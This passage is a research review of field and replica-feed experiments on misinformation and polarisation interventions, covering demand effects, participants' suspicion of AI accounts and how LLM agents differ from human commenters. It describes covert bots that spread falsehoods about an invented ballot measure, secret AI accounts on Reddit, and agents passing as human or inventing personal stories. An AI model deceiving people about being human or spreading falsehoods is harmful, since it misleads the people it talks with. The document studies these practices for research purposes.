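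These figures are smaller than the 9 to 10% from surveys, but the change from survey to platform is only one possible reason. Survey participants have to look at the prompt, while Facebook users can scroll past an ad. Researchers choose which false headlines a survey includes, but on a platform they have to rely on classifiers or ratings of whole websites to identify false content, and errors in these make an effect look smaller.

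### Inoculation in two replica feeds

Psychological inoculation is meant to teach people to recognise manipulation before they encounter it. For *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (2022), Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues made five short videos about techniques such as scapegoating and emotionally manipulative language. In six controlled experiments with 6,464 people, the videos made viewers better at recognising the techniques and improved their decisions about what to share.

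The researchers then ran two of the videos as ads on YouTube, in a study with 22,632 people. Participants later answered a question about which manipulative technique a made-up post used, and those who had watched a video did about 5% better. The treatment was realistic because people saw the ads while browsing normally, but the outcome was measured with a quiz question, which social media users don't face when they see a manipulative post. The study therefore doesn't show whether viewers would notice a technique unprompted, or share less if they did.

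Two teams have used a replica feed to test this. In *Psychological inoculation protects against the social media infodemic* (McPhedran, Ratajczak and colleagues, 2023), 2,430 people in the UK used a mock site with 30 posts, 15 of which were real examples of misinformation. Before seeing the feed, one group did a short training session that warned them about misinformation, listed features that can help identify it, and asked them to choose and rank the three most important.

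The training reduced the odds of liking misinformation (odds ratio 0.41) and of sharing it (0.44). A person who would otherwise like 5% of misinformation posts would like about 2% after the training. Warning tags like Facebook's had a smaller effect on likes (0.67) and no statistically significant effect on sharing.

Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025) got far less encouraging results in *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*. They ran five studies on Yourfeed, the replica feed that measures how long people look at each post. The first had no treatment. The other four tested the YouTube study's video on emotional language, with about 950 people in each. Their participants scrolled through part of the feed, watched either this video or an unrelated one on a topic such as bananas or curling, and then kept scrolling.

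| Experiment | Treatment | Posts in the feed | Effect on sharing the targeted posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| McPhedran and colleagues | Training session | Real misinformation and legitimate posts, half of each | Odds of sharing cut by 56% |
| Wang and colleagues, studies 2 and 3 | Video of about 90 seconds | Real tweets | None detected |
| Wang and colleagues, study 4 | Same video | Made-up posts using five manipulative techniques, and neutral posts | None detected |
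| Wang and colleagues, study 5 | Same video | Made-up posts using emotional manipulation only, and neutral posts | Small reduction (0.16 standard deviations) |

### Why two replica feeds can disagree

The treatments differed, and people who have to choose and rank warning signs probably remember them better than people who watch a video. McPhedran and colleagues' participants also went straight from a warning about misinformation to a feed in which half the posts were misinformation. McPhedran and colleagues cite an estimate that fake news makes up less than 1% of what Americans see in a day. Staying alert through a hundred ordinary posts to catch one false one is much harder.

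The two teams also measured different things. McPhedran and colleagues counted engagement with posts that fact-checkers or reporters had found to be misinformation. In their studies with real tweets, Wang and colleagues measured whether people engaged less with emotional language, but many emotional tweets are honest. Someone who understood the video might still like a stranger's happy news about a new baby. The null results in studies 2 and 3 are therefore weaker evidence against inoculation than they look.

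Study 4 is harder to dismiss, because its emotional posts came from the same set that researchers had used to show that the video works. In study 5, where emotional manipulation was the only manipulation technique in the feed, people who had seen the video shared less of it. In study 4, where the feed also contained personal attacks, false dilemmas and other techniques, this effect did not appear. Wang and colleagues calculated that the study 4 data were about fifty times as likely if the video had no effect on sharing as if it reduced it.

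Both studies used the same site with the same buttons, so the look of the feed can't explain the difference. It probably comes from the posts around the targeted ones. When every suspicious post is suspicious in the way the video has just described, the feed works a bit like a quiz on the video. With other material mixed in, people have to notice for themselves when the lesson applies.

Click rates are another sign of how realistic a feed is. Wang and colleagues' participants clicked on 19.9% of the made-up posts and 13.3% of the real tweets, while a field study found that Facebook users clicked on 8.3% of what they saw. Among the real tweets, negative ones got more shares and positive ones more likes, much as on actual platforms, but the made-up posts showed no clear relationship between emotion and engagement. Even a convincing copy of X may therefore fail to reproduce how people behave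 there if researchers fill it with made-up posts.

### A field test that could not give an answer

Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues (2025) tested the inoculation video on a live platform by running it as an ad on Twitter, in *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour*. They targeted half of a list of 967,640 accounts with the 30-second video and the other half with a video about how children learn. They found no meaningful change in what people posted or retweeted.

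This result doesn't show that inoculation failed, because at most 7.5% of the accounts in the analysis had watched the video, and the researchers couldn't tell which ones. For privacy reasons, Twitter aimed the ads at only about 30% of the listed accounts and filled the rest of the audience with other users. Only about a quarter of the targeted people saw the video.

A rough calculation shows how badly this weakens the test. Suppose the video reduces viewers' sharing of unreliable links by 5%, in line with the better results for accuracy prompts. The average reduction across the treatment group would then be 0.05 × 0.075, or less than 0.4%. In the first of the two campaigns, the treatment group posted 39,055 links to unreliable sites, so the video would have prevented about 150. Chance alone would typically make two counts of that size differ by about 280, even if every link were an independent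 event.

The paper describes the targets as people who had shared misinformation, but the researchers chose them from followers of accounts that had posted it. Only 0.47% of the links these people posted went to unreliable sites, so many of them probably had no misinformation sharing to reduce. Lin and Pennycook found effects only among recent sharers.

### Ways of experimenting on a live platform

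Advertising is the easiest way for outsiders to reach users of a live platform, but the company's software determines who sees the ads. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues, 2026) compares seven approaches, from surveys and replicas to trials on live platforms, and rates each as low, medium or high on nine properties. These include realism, control, scale, ease of replication and independence from the platform.

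A platform can run the trial itself, as Meta did with its accuracy prompts. It can change any part of the site and record everything users do, so Condom-Tibau and colleagues rate this approach highly for realism, control and scale. They rate it low for independence because the company decides which questions researchers may ask.

Researchers can also pay people to install a browser extension, a small program that alters web pages as they load. According to *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024), a guide to the method, an extension can move posts up or down the feed and edit a post's text or the number of likes it appears to have. Participants still use their own accounts and see posts from their own friends and news sources. But an extension can't alter a phone app, it can stop working whenever the site changes its code, and only some people are willing to install one.

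The newest option is to run experiments on open platforms such as Bluesky, a site similar to X that lets outsiders build feeds, apps and moderation services for its users. A researcher could offer a feed there and randomly vary how it ranks posts for different subscribers, without asking the company to run the trial. Condom-Tibau and colleagues argue that no older method offers the same combination of realism and independence. Findings from Bluesky might still not hold on X or Facebook, where the users and the culture are different.

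The ratings in the paper are the researchers' own judgements, which they discussed for about four months until they all agreed. They help in choosing a method, but they don't measure how often each method gives the right answer. The paper also calculates correlations between the properties, for example to show that more realistic approaches tend to allow less control, but these are based on the same judgements of just six approaches.

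A single rating for realism can mislead because Condom-Tibau and colleagues' definition covers the setting, the participants and the outcome, and an experiment can be realistic in one of these but not another. The YouTube study of inoculation ran on a live platform, but we can learn more about sharing from the Yourfeed studies because they gave people something to share.

Few interventions are tested on live platforms, largely because of the cost. *Independently testing prosocial interventions* (Grüning, Kamin and colleagues, 2025) summarises a workshop at which 31 researchers from universities, companies and civil society discussed the problem. It cites an estimate that only 2% of online safety studies over twenty years were field experiments. Teams keep building their own extensions and replicas from scratch, which is expensive and makes the results hard to compare.

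They mostly propose ways to share the work. Researchers could publish their code in well-maintained repositories and pool what they know about recruiting participants. A research centre could maintain a basic extension for others to adapt, and perhaps a standing panel of people who have installed it and can opt into new studies. With such a panel, researchers could give the same people the same treatment in a replica and then in their own feeds, which none of the experiments in this section did.

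### Changing real feeds for six months

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) used a browser extension to change the order and content of people's real feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X from September 2024 to February 2025, a period that included a US presidential election. When a participant opened one of the sites on a computer, the extension sent the top 30 to 50 posts to the researchers' server, which returned an altered list.

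The researchers randomly assigned 9,386 people to a control group, whose feeds stayed as they were, or to one of five new rankings. Three of these came from a competition that a panel of experts judged. The rankings did the following:

- moved posts up if they showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning
- did the same, and also moved insults and moral outrage down
- replaced political posts with ones that challenged stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans
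- replaced political and social posts with ones that a language model expected supporters of both parties to value
- added news from 95 credible sources with a range of political leanings

The main target was affective polarisation, how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other. Across all five rankings, it fell by 0.027 standard deviations, about a seventh of a conventionally small effect. On a scale from 0 to 100, the gap between people's ratings of the two parties narrowed by about 1.5 points. Affective polarisation in the US has been growing by roughly 0.6 points a year, so Stray and colleagues equate the change to reversing about two and a half years of growth.

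All five rankings moved polarisation in the same direction, but only two had statistically significant effects individually: the one that also demoted insults and outrage (0.042) and the one that added news (0.044). The five estimates don't differ by much more than chance would produce, so the experiment is better evidence that rankings like these can help than it is for any one of them being the best.

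Even the pooled result calls for caution. Stray and colleagues had chosen ten main outcomes in advance, and polarisation was one of three that changed. They report its significance only as p < 0.05, so it would probably not remain significant after a strict correction for ten tests. They found no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy with the other side or support for partisan violence. Survey responses also fell from 5,700 just before the election to 3,739 before the inauguration in January. The researchers found no sign that dropout rates differed between groups, so the dropout mainly makes the estimates less precise and less representative.

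The rankings also changed how much time people spent on the sites. Time on Facebook fell by 0.37 minutes a day and time on Reddit by 0.2 minutes, but time on X rose by 0.32 minutes. Participants reported slightly worse experiences on social media, mostly those whose feeds had extra news or stereotype-challenging posts. A short replica session could easily miss this effect, since people may become annoyed over three months by a feed they found mildly interesting for fifteen minutes.

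None of the five rankings had a matching replica experiment, so we can't use the Challenge to measure how much an effect shrinks between a replica and a real feed. The nearest comparison is with other attempts to reduce polarisation, most of which lasted a single session. A meta-analysis that Stray and colleagues cite found that these had an average effect of 5.4 points on the same scale, more than three times the effect in the Challenge. But many people do most of their scrolling on phones, where the extension couldn't change their feeds, so the participants got only part of the treatment.

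Stray and colleagues expect larger effects if a platform adopted such a ranking for everyone, because politicians and other prominent users would then have a reason to post more constructively. That is plausible, but those users might also learn to write divisive posts that the ranking scores as constructive. An experiment that changes the feeds of a few thousand scattered people can't show how they would respond.

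### Direction, size and duration

The evidence that replicas get the *direction* of an effect right is strongest for accuracy prompts. These prompts improved what people shared in surveys and in a scrolling feed, and also when they were sent as private messages on Twitter or shown as ads on two platforms, at least among people who had recently shared misinformation. Inoculation has no comparable record, because its one live test of sharing reached too few people. Both ideas, like the topics in the reviews of laboratory research, had done well in cheaper experiments before they were tested on live platforms, so a typical new finding from a replica deserves less confidence.

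The *size* of an effect is much less dependable. Accuracy prompts had about a quarter to two thirds as much effect on live platforms as in surveys, which fits the rough guess, from older laboratory research, that an effect will halve in the field. Some of the shrinkage comes from weak delivery, which a platform could avoid by putting the prompt where nobody can miss it, as Capraro and Celadin did with their share button. A forecast from a replica should therefore specify how the platform would deliver the treatment and to whom. The same prompt might reduce sharing by 6% among active sharers who see it every day and have no measurable effect on everyone else.

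Replica feeds provide almost no evidence of how long an effect lasts, because the session usually ends within minutes of the treatment. On Facebook, a few prompts spread over three weeks had an effect within the hour, but researchers detected no effect over the whole period. On Twitter, several prompts a day kept working for as long as the campaigns ran. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, the new rankings were still in place when participants answered the last survey. So an effect can last for weeks or months if the treatment continues, but these trials don't show that it lasts after the treatment stops.

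The choice of time window can also create an effect that isn't there. Roozenbeek and colleagues reanalysed their Twitter data using windows ranging from an hour either side of the campaign's start to the whole study. Depending on the window, they found significant effects in one direction, significant effects in the other, or hardly any. Yet so few people in the data had seen the video that a real effect would have been nearly impossible to detect. They recommend that researchers decide before collecting data how long they expect an effect to last, and keep to that window.

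## Do people behave differently because they know they are being studied?

People do change their behaviour when they know they are in a study, though few people in online surveys seem to work out what the researchers hope to find and then help them find it. In replica feeds, people react to far more posts than they probably would on a real site. AI participants add another problem, because people who suspect that some accounts are programs may respond to that suspicion as well as to what the accounts write.

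### Guessing what the researcher wants

Orne (1962), in *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment*, described how far people will go for an experimenter. When a researcher asked acquaintances to do five push-ups as a favour, they typically replied "Why?" Others, who had first agreed to take part in a brief experiment, typically replied "Where?" In another trial, the experimenter gave a participant some 2,000 sheets of random digits, each requiring 224 additions, took away the participant's watch and promised to return eventually. The experimenter gave up after five and a half hours, before the participant did. People kept going for hours even when they had to tear each finished sheet into at least 32 pieces. Afterwards they said they had taken the task for something like an endurance test.

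These were informal trials with three or four people in each group, but Orne concluded from them that volunteers usually want a study to succeed. They look for clues to its purpose and, often without realising it, behave in ways that support the hypothesis. These clues, which Orne called demand characteristics, include rumours about the study, the way researchers recruit people, the experimenter's manner and the procedure itself. For example, anyone who takes the same test before and after a treatment can tell that the researchers expect a change.

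Donkers and Ziegler asked participants for their opinions on basic income both before and after they used the site, which gave them a clue to the study's purpose. Yet those opinions barely changed in five of the six conditions. Perhaps people couldn't tell how the researchers expected their opinions to change. Orne suspected that clues have the most influence when they convey a study's purpose without making it obvious. When the purpose is unclear, people guess different things, and when it is blatant, some try so hard to be honest that they lean away from the answer they think is expected.

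Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, distinguish demand effects from two other kinds of bias. Suppose people using a curiosity app ask more questions than a control group. This is a demand effect if they ask more because they have guessed that the researchers want questions. It is an observation effect, often called a Hawthorne effect, if they are on their best behaviour because someone is recording them. It is social desirability bias if they want to seem thoughtful, whatever the researchers are hoping for.

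When a study compares two versions of a simulated platform, participants' awareness of being observed usually distorts the comparison less than demand effects, in which participants respond to clues about what the researchers expect. The software records everyone in both versions, but the treated group may see clues that the control group doesn't, which can distort the comparison directly.

### Telling people the hypothesis

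Mummolo and Peterson tested Orne's worry by revealing the hypothesis to some participants and not to others. They repeated five designs from political science with more than 12,000 people. In one, people chose between news items from outlets such as Fox News and MSNBC, and the hypothesis was that they would prefer an outlet friendly to their own party. The researchers then calculated how much the treatment effect changed when people knew the hypothesis:

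D = (T₁ − C₁) − (T₀ − C₀)

T₁ and C₁ are the average responses of the treatment and control groups among people who knew the hypothesis. T₀ and C₀ are the same averages among people who were not told it. If participants try to help confirm the hypothesis, D should be positive.

The effect of telling participants the hypothesis was close to zero in almost every test. In the one borderline result, informed people were slightly less likely to confirm the hypothesis, and this didn't reappear when the researchers repeated the experiment. They then offered some people a 25-cent bonus for answers that supported the hypothesis. On Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, the bonus raised one treatment effect by 14 percentage points and another by about five. It had no detectable effect in samples from a survey company. So some people can produce the expected result when they are paid to,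 but they don't seem to do so otherwise.

This test was less sensitive than you'd expect from the number of participants, because many people didn't take in the hypothesis even when the researchers told them what it was. In the news experiment, telling participants the hypothesis raised the share who later picked it from a list by only 19 percentage points. If learning the hypothesis shifted a person's response by 10 points, the average would move by only about 2 points (0.19 × 10), which would be easy to miss.

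*Hey, participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention*, a 2019 blog post, discusses a reply to Mummolo and Peterson and attributes to a researcher named Sood the view that demand effects are absent only because participants are inattentive. Mummolo and Peterson also think inattention is part of the explanation. Inattention is a problem for experimenters too, since people who don't read the hypothesis may not read the treatment either.

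Mummolo and Peterson also looked at people who could guess a hypothesis without help. The treatment effect in the next experiment these participants took was about six points larger for them than for the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Even if the whole difference came from participants doing what they thought the researchers expected, those who guessed correctly made up only 38% of the sample, so it would inflate the average effect by two or three points. When the researchers subtracted three points from each of 40 effects in other survey experiments, only two lost statistical significance.

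de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, developed a way to calculate how much damage demand could do. The researcher tells some participants that the study predicts a high response and others that it predicts a low one. If the accidental clues in an ordinary experiment are weaker than these deliberate signals, undistorted behaviour should lie between the two averages. Here is how it might work for the curiosity app, with invented figures for the number of questions each person asks:

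| | Told to expect more questions | Told to expect fewer questions |
|---|---|---|
| With the curiosity prompt | 2.5 | 2.3 |
| Without the prompt | 2.1 | 1.9 |

Demand would exaggerate the prompt's effect most if it lowered the control group's figure and raised the treated group's in the original experiment. To allow for this, the researcher subtracts the highest control figure from the lowest treated one, which gives 2.3 − 2.1, or 0.2 questions, so the prompt has a positive effect even on the most pessimistic assumption. If demand instead raised the control group's figure and lowered the treated group's, the effect is 2.5 − 1.9, or 0.6 questions.

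De Quidt and colleagues estimated bounds on demand effects that averaged 0.13 standard deviations across 11 classic tasks, and concluded that typical demand effects are probably modest. But many effects in replica research are modest too. In their second experiment, Vuk and colleagues' bot raised the number of arguments people mentioned by 0.11 standard deviations, so a demand effect of 0.13 could account for the whole increase. *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, a later review by de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson, concludes that good design is normally enough to deal with the problem.

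### From surveys to live discussions

Theorists expect few demand effects in online surveys, as Mummolo and Peterson point out. The software runs everything, so no researcher is there to signal approval or disapproval. Each person sees one version of the treatment, usually a few sentences in a longer questionnaire, and doesn't know what the other versions contain.

Some of this also applies to replica platforms. Donkers and Ziegler's participants interacted only with software, and those who met the hostile group of AI users had no way of knowing that a milder group existed. The survey evidence is therefore a fairly good guide to a treatment like that.

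Telling participants the hypothesis is a less useful test when the treatment is itself a request. Neubrander and colleagues' app greeted some people with a message that encouraged curiosity, which already revealed most of the hypothesis. On a real platform, the same message would come from a company, and users might question it, as Orne's acquaintances did when they asked "Why?" instead of "Where?" Revealing the hypothesis can't test for that, but changing who seems to be asking could. For example, one group could be told that the message came from the app's developers, and another that it came from the researchers.

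A live discussion demands more attention than a survey question, so participants are more likely to notice clues about the study's purpose. In a group, one person who guesses the purpose can tell the rest. But behaving the way the researchers seem to want takes more effort in a discussion, because participants would have to pretend for fifteen minutes rather than tick a different box.

### Instructions and the wish to be useful

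Researchers' instructions can affect behavior more than participants' guesses about the study. Butler and colleagues showed 201 Americans ten true and ten false health claims in a replica feed. They told half, in one sentence, to gain as many followers as possible, and the other half to behave as they would on social media. Those told to gain followers shared an average of 2.06 false claims, about 70% more than the other group's 1.22. They also shared about 70% more true claims, although the two groups believed the false claims about equally.

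Telling participants to behave normally doesn't ensure that they will. In a second study by Butler and colleagues, 48 people were given this instruction and could move on from any post after a second and a half without reacting. They still reacted to 83% of the posts, about ten times the rate at which Facebook users clicked in the field study that Wang and colleagues cite. One participant said they would skip most posts on a real site, but "I didn't want to just skip everything." About 70% of participants agreed that the simulation felt realistic, so finding a feed realistic doesn't mean that people use it as they would a real one.

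Part of the excess probably came from showing one post per page, since people clicked far less in Wang and colleagues' scrolling feed. The participant who made the remark about skipping was trying to do the job properly, not to confirm a hypothesis, though Butler and colleagues call the remark a demand effect. Mummolo and Peterson's method wouldn't detect this kind of effort, because conscientious people react to more posts whether or not they know the hypothesis.

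When people behave differently because they know they are being studied, a replica feed doesn't reliably show how often they normally share things. The treatment's effect could also change, since a reminder to think about accuracy is less useful to someone who already considers each post carefully.

Donkers and Ziegler asked participants both to use the platform normally and to form an opinion on the topic. Few people open X to form an opinion. A person who has ten minutes to form one on basic income has a reason to read both sides and little reason to join the argument, which may partly explain why participants wrote so few comments. Everyone received the same instructions, so the instructions can't explain the differences between conditions, but they may have changed the size of those differences. People looking for information may find a hostile crowd more frustrating than people looking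 for entertainment would.

The simplest remedy is to vary the instructions. If a hostile crowd discourages people from commenting both when they are told to form an opinion and when they are told just to pass the time, the finding is less likely to depend on the task.

### Suspecting that someone is an AI

In the student experiment on Thanksgiving, Chakraborty and colleagues asked students afterwards whether they thought anyone in their discussion was an AI. Among those who answered, 61% of 71 students in the threads with no AI said yes, compared with 66% of 67 in the threads with generic agents and 64% of 70 in the threads with persona agents.

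Signal detection theory offers a way to separate people's ability to tell two situations apart from their general readiness to say yes. It uses two rates. The hit rate, H, is the share who say yes when an AI is present, which is about 65% across the two kinds of AI thread. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share who say yes when no AI is present, here 61%. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between them:

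d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The function z converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. For the students, the sum is:

d′ = z(0.65) − z(0.61) = 0.39 − 0.28 ≈ 0.1

A d′ of 0 means people can't tell the difference. With a d′ of 0.1 and no bias towards either answer, a person would be right about 52% of the time. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.3 to 0.5, and would be wider after allowing for the small number of threads. The students may have had no ability to detect AI or a slight one, but the data rule out a strong one.

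Students in every condition had a reason to say yes, because they had been told on the consent form that AI agents might take part. The question itself may have been another clue, and it covered the whole thread, which had about 25 people on average. If a student thinks each of 24 other accounts has a 4% chance of being an AI, the chance that at least one is an AI is 1 − 0.96²⁴, or 62%. So the high figures don't show that students suspected most of the accounts they read.

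They do change the meaning of the control group. Adding AI to a discussion can affect people through what the AI writes and through their belief that an AI is there. If w is the effect of the writing and b is the effect of the belief, and the two simply add together, the difference between the AI threads and the control threads is:

w + (0.65 − 0.61) × b = w + 0.04b

Even if believing an AI was taking part made students feel less heard by a full point on the seven-point scale, the comparison would pick up only 0.04 points of that effect. The experiment by Chakraborty and colleagues barely changed what students believed, so it is a fairly clean test of what the agents wrote but provides almost no information about the effects of suspicion. Its control group also can't stand in for a discussion whose members assume everyone is human. Suspicion may have made students in all nine threads write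 less or care less about the replies, and comparing the threads would not reveal this.

### Spotting individual accounts

People are also bad at picking out which accounts are AI. *Human Perception of LLM-generated Text Content in Social Media Environments* reports a test in which 1,095 people each read the first five replies in two threads from the *LLMs Among Us* experiment. They knew that some of the replies came from bots and had to pick out which ones. They classified 42% of the replies correctly, the same share as the people who had talked to the bots in the original experiment.

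Most of the replies in the original experiment came from bots, and readers tended to label replies as human, which alone would have lowered their scores. A score below 50% therefore doesn't show that people were worse than chance at telling bots from humans. The number of perfect scores is easier to interpret. Fifty-four people classified all five replies correctly in one of their two threads, while about 66 would have done so if everyone had tossed a coin for each reply. The bots ran on GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, which current models far surpass, so readers would probably find the task no easier today.

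Readers felt much less comfortable with replies they believed were from bots. Suspecting a bot may have made them uncomfortable, or they may have suspected one because something about the reply already made them uncomfortable. The study didn't randomise what readers believed, so its results don't show which explanation is right.

Without a warning, people may not think about bots. In *Sleeper Social Bots*, college students spent about twenty minutes discussing an invented ballot measure with five bots and five members of the research team. According to the researchers, the students weren't aware of the bots, and those who tried to identify them afterwards were mostly wrong, though the paper gives no figures. The demonstrations also took place in early 2024, when fewer people had reason to expect a program to argue with them. Still, the contrast with the Thanksgiving threads suggests that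 the warning, or two more years of experience with AI, can make people much more suspicious.

Asking participants afterward whether they were suspicious is also an imperfect measure. Orne described a "pact of ignorance" in which a participant who has seen through a study pretends not to have, because admitting it might make their data useless, and the experimenter is happy not to ask further. People may therefore report too little suspicion in a study that conceals its bots. If the consent form mentioned bots, participants have no reason to hide their suspicion and may report too much.

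Participants who suspect that some accounts are bots aren't necessarily behaving unrealistically, because people on real platforms suspect this too. *Чому люди бачать ботів там, де їх немає* ("Why people see bots where there are none"), an October 2026 article by the Ukrainian outlet Texty, summarises a 2023 Indiana University study which found that people overestimate both how common bots are on social media and their own ability to recognise them. People also think bots influence others more than themselves. The article adds that calling an opponent a bot is a convenient way to avoid answering their argument.

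If ordinary users of X already suspect many accounts of being bots, a replica where nobody is suspicious imitates X poorly. But users of X probably suspect mostly strangers and political opponents, while a warning on a consent form applies to every account in the replica. In an experiment like Donkers and Ziegler's, any participants who dismissed the hostile accounts as bots would have had less reason to change their opinions, and the same posts from people they knew might have affected them more.

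### What to tell participants

Researchers have three main options for what to tell participants about the AI accounts, and each has a drawback. They can conceal the accounts and explain everything afterwards, as Donkers and Ziegler did after an ethics review. People then react to accounts they may take for human, but they haven't agreed to be misled and find out too late to avoid it. Researchers can instead warn everyone that AI might be present, as Chakraborty and colleagues did. This is more honest, but it makes the control group suspicious. Or they can label every AI account, which leaves people in no doubt but prevents researchers from studying how people respond to AI they take for human.

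Concealment also affects later studies. In 1962, Orne noted that college students knew enough about psychologists' tricks that they often distrusted even honest psychologists. One told him, "Psychologists always lie!" People on sites like Prolific may take part in many studies. Someone who has just learned that thirty users in one study were programs will probably be more suspicious in the next, even if everyone there is human.

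Mummolo and Peterson argue that researchers may often not need to deceive people about a study's hypothesis, since revealing it made so little difference. That argument doesn't apply to deception about whether other participants are human. People who know that a study is about curiosity have little reason to distrust a reply, but a reply might mean something different to them if they know a program wrote it. Researchers can therefore be vague about the hypothesis while still being honest about whether accounts are run by AI.

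Explaining a deception afterwards works better in some cases than others. The bots in *Sleeper Social Bots* spread five falsehoods about a ballot measure that didn't exist, so a participant who remembered one of them wouldn't be wrong about a real law. A bot that invents a personal tragedy to win an argument about a real policy could leave a stronger impression, and some people may keep their new opinion after they learn the story was false. Researchers using a replica can at least reach everyone afterwards. The University of Zurich researchers who ran secret accounts on Reddit had no consent form and no list of everyone who had read their comments.

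### Separating belief from presence

To find out what suspicion does, researchers have to randomise what people believe separately from who is actually there. The standard design has four groups. Here they are with invented ratings of how heard people felt, on a seven-point scale:

| | Told that everyone is human | Told that some accounts are AI |
|---|---|---|
| Only humans reply | 5.0 | 4.2 |
| AI accounts also reply | 5.3 | 4.5 |

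In this example, the AI's replies raise the rating by 0.3 whatever people believe, and the belief that AI is present lowers it by 0.8 whoever replies. An experiment with only two groups, one with humans and one with openly labelled AI, would find ratings of 5.0 and 4.5. The researchers might conclude that AI accounts are bad at making people feel heard, even though the AI's replies raised the rating and the label lowered it. Vuk and colleagues used part of this design by giving the same bot different names, but they had no group that expected an AI and didn't get one.

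Two of the four groups receive false information. Researchers can avoid this by telling people the true odds. They could set up one pool of discussions in which 80% include AI accounts and another in which 20% do, assign people to a pool at random, and tell them the figure for theirs. Each pool would still contain discussions with and without AI, but the estimate of the effect of the AI's writing would be less precise. With 100 discussions per pool, researchers would compare 80 discussions with 20 instead of 50 with 50. That makes the variance of the estimate about 56% larger (1/80 + 1/20, compared with 1/50 + 1/50), so each pool would need about 156 discussions to be as informative as an evenly split pool of 100.

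The odds will change only some people's beliefs, as with Mummolo and Peterson's statements of the hypothesis, so the researchers also have to ask people what they believed. Suppose 40% of people in the low-odds pool and 70% in the high-odds pool suspect an AI, and ratings are 0.24 points lower in the high-odds pool after accounting for the difference in how many discussions include AI. If the odds affect ratings only by changing beliefs, ratings fell by 0.24 ÷ 0.30, or 0.8 points, among the people whose beliefs changed. In the Thanksgiving experiment, belief differed by only four percentage points between conditions, so the same division would turn a chance difference of 0.1 points into an apparent effect of 2.5 points.

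## Do the AI agents in these experiments behave like the accounts they stand for?

In some experiments the agents stand in for ordinary people, and there is fairly clear evidence that they are politer, disagree less and sound more like each other than people do, even when readers struggle to tell their comments from human ones. Other experiments use agents to represent AI accounts that someone might meet on a real platform. It is harder to judge how realistic these agents are, because researchers know little about the AI accounts now in use.

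### Standing in for people, or for AI

Donkers and Ziegler's hostile accounts stand for hostile people. Vuk and colleagues' bot, which added missing arguments to group chats, stands only for itself, and a platform could already deploy the same bot. The bots in *Sleeper Social Bots* stand for covert accounts that someone might run to mislead voters.

Whether an agent's behaviour is accurate depends on the kind of account it stands for. An agent that answers an insult with a courteous paragraph misrepresents an angry voter, but it accurately represents an AI account if real AI accounts also answer insults politely. This affects construct validity, because it concerns what the researchers can justifiably call the treatment.

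In the Thanksgiving experiment, the researchers wanted to know how AI accounts affect a discussion. The persona agents wrote about their own family dinners, as people do, but their realism depends on whether AI accounts on real platforms would invent such memories.

### Politer, and more alike

Before that experiment, Chakraborty and colleagues had agents write comments for 120 real Reddit threads about entertainment, gaming, technology and relationships. The original comments were posted before ChatGPT's release, so people almost certainly wrote them. In each run, agents using OpenAI's GPT-5.2 added fifteen comments one at a time, reading the thread so far before each one. The generic and persona agents were the same kinds as in the later experiment, and each persona came with five comments by real users who wrote in its style.

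| Average | People | Generic agents | Persona agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity (0 to 1) | 0.108 | 0.028 | 0.035 |
| Positive tone (−1 to 1) | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| Words per comment | 34 | 79 | 36 |
| Similarity between comments (1 is the highest) | 0.225 | 0.541 | 0.458 |

With personas, the agents wrote comments almost exactly as long as people's, but their toxicity stayed at about a third of the human level. Reading a more toxic conversation barely made the agents more toxic. Generic agents that joined after 25 human comments scored only 0.012 higher on toxicity than those that saw just the opening post, while the gap between generic agents and people was 0.080.

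Persona agents' comments were twice as similar to one another as people's comments were. Length can't explain the difference, because the persona agents wrote about as much as people did. Topic also affects the similarity score, but here agents and people were responding to the same posts. The score stayed at 0.459 even when the researchers made underrepresented groups much more common, for example by choosing a female persona 80% of the time in technology threads, although the conversation turned to different subjects.

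A crowd this polite could distort an experiment on civility, because a new design would have little rudeness to reduce. Researchers can tell agents to be hostile, as Donkers and Ziegler did, but then the amount of hostility depends on their instructions rather than on how people behave.

Agents also disagree less than the people they imitate. Cirulli, Cimini and Palermo (2025), in *How Large Language Models play humans in online conversations*, removed real comments from 2016 threads in two Reddit communities, one for supporters of Donald Trump and one for supporters of Hillary Clinton. They gave GPT-4 each commenter's history from the previous year and asked it to write the missing comment. In the Trump community, 22% of these histories opposed Trump, and in the Clinton community 11% opposed Clinton. Yet GPT-4 wrote almost no comments against either candidate. Even when given an invented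 history of strong opposition, it opposed the candidate in fewer than 30% of its comments, whereas with an invented history of support it wrote supportive comments more than half the time. GPT-4 also classified the comments, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the imbalance is large.

### Passing as human

Agents can still fool readers. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues showed people a Reddit post with two conversations side by side, one real and one written by a model, and asked which one people had written. The 203 participants in the analysis chose wrongly 39% of the time.

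Bouleimen and colleagues compare this with the 30% error rate often treated as a pass in Alan Turing's test of machine conversation. But a person who guesses between two conversations is wrong 50% of the time, so readers could tell them apart to some extent. If they recognised the human conversation in a share k of the pairs and guessed in the rest, then:

k + (1 − k) ÷ 2 = 0.61

This gives a k of 0.22, as if readers knew the answer about one time in five and guessed the rest of the time. They were right more often with GPT-4o (66%) than with Llama 3 70B, an older model from Meta (56%). The best readers mostly mentioned style, such as excessive formality, and some noticed that the AI users agreed with each other too much.

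The test provides little evidence of how agents would behave on a replica platform, because the researchers copied much of the behaviour from people. For every comment, they told the model whom to answer and roughly how many words to write. On a replica platform, the software has to decide whether an account replies at all, to whom, and when it stops replying. A person who has been insulted might leave, insult the other user back or complain to a friend. An agent that always stays and explains its position could give participants a false idea of what happens after an insult, even if every comment it writes sounds human.

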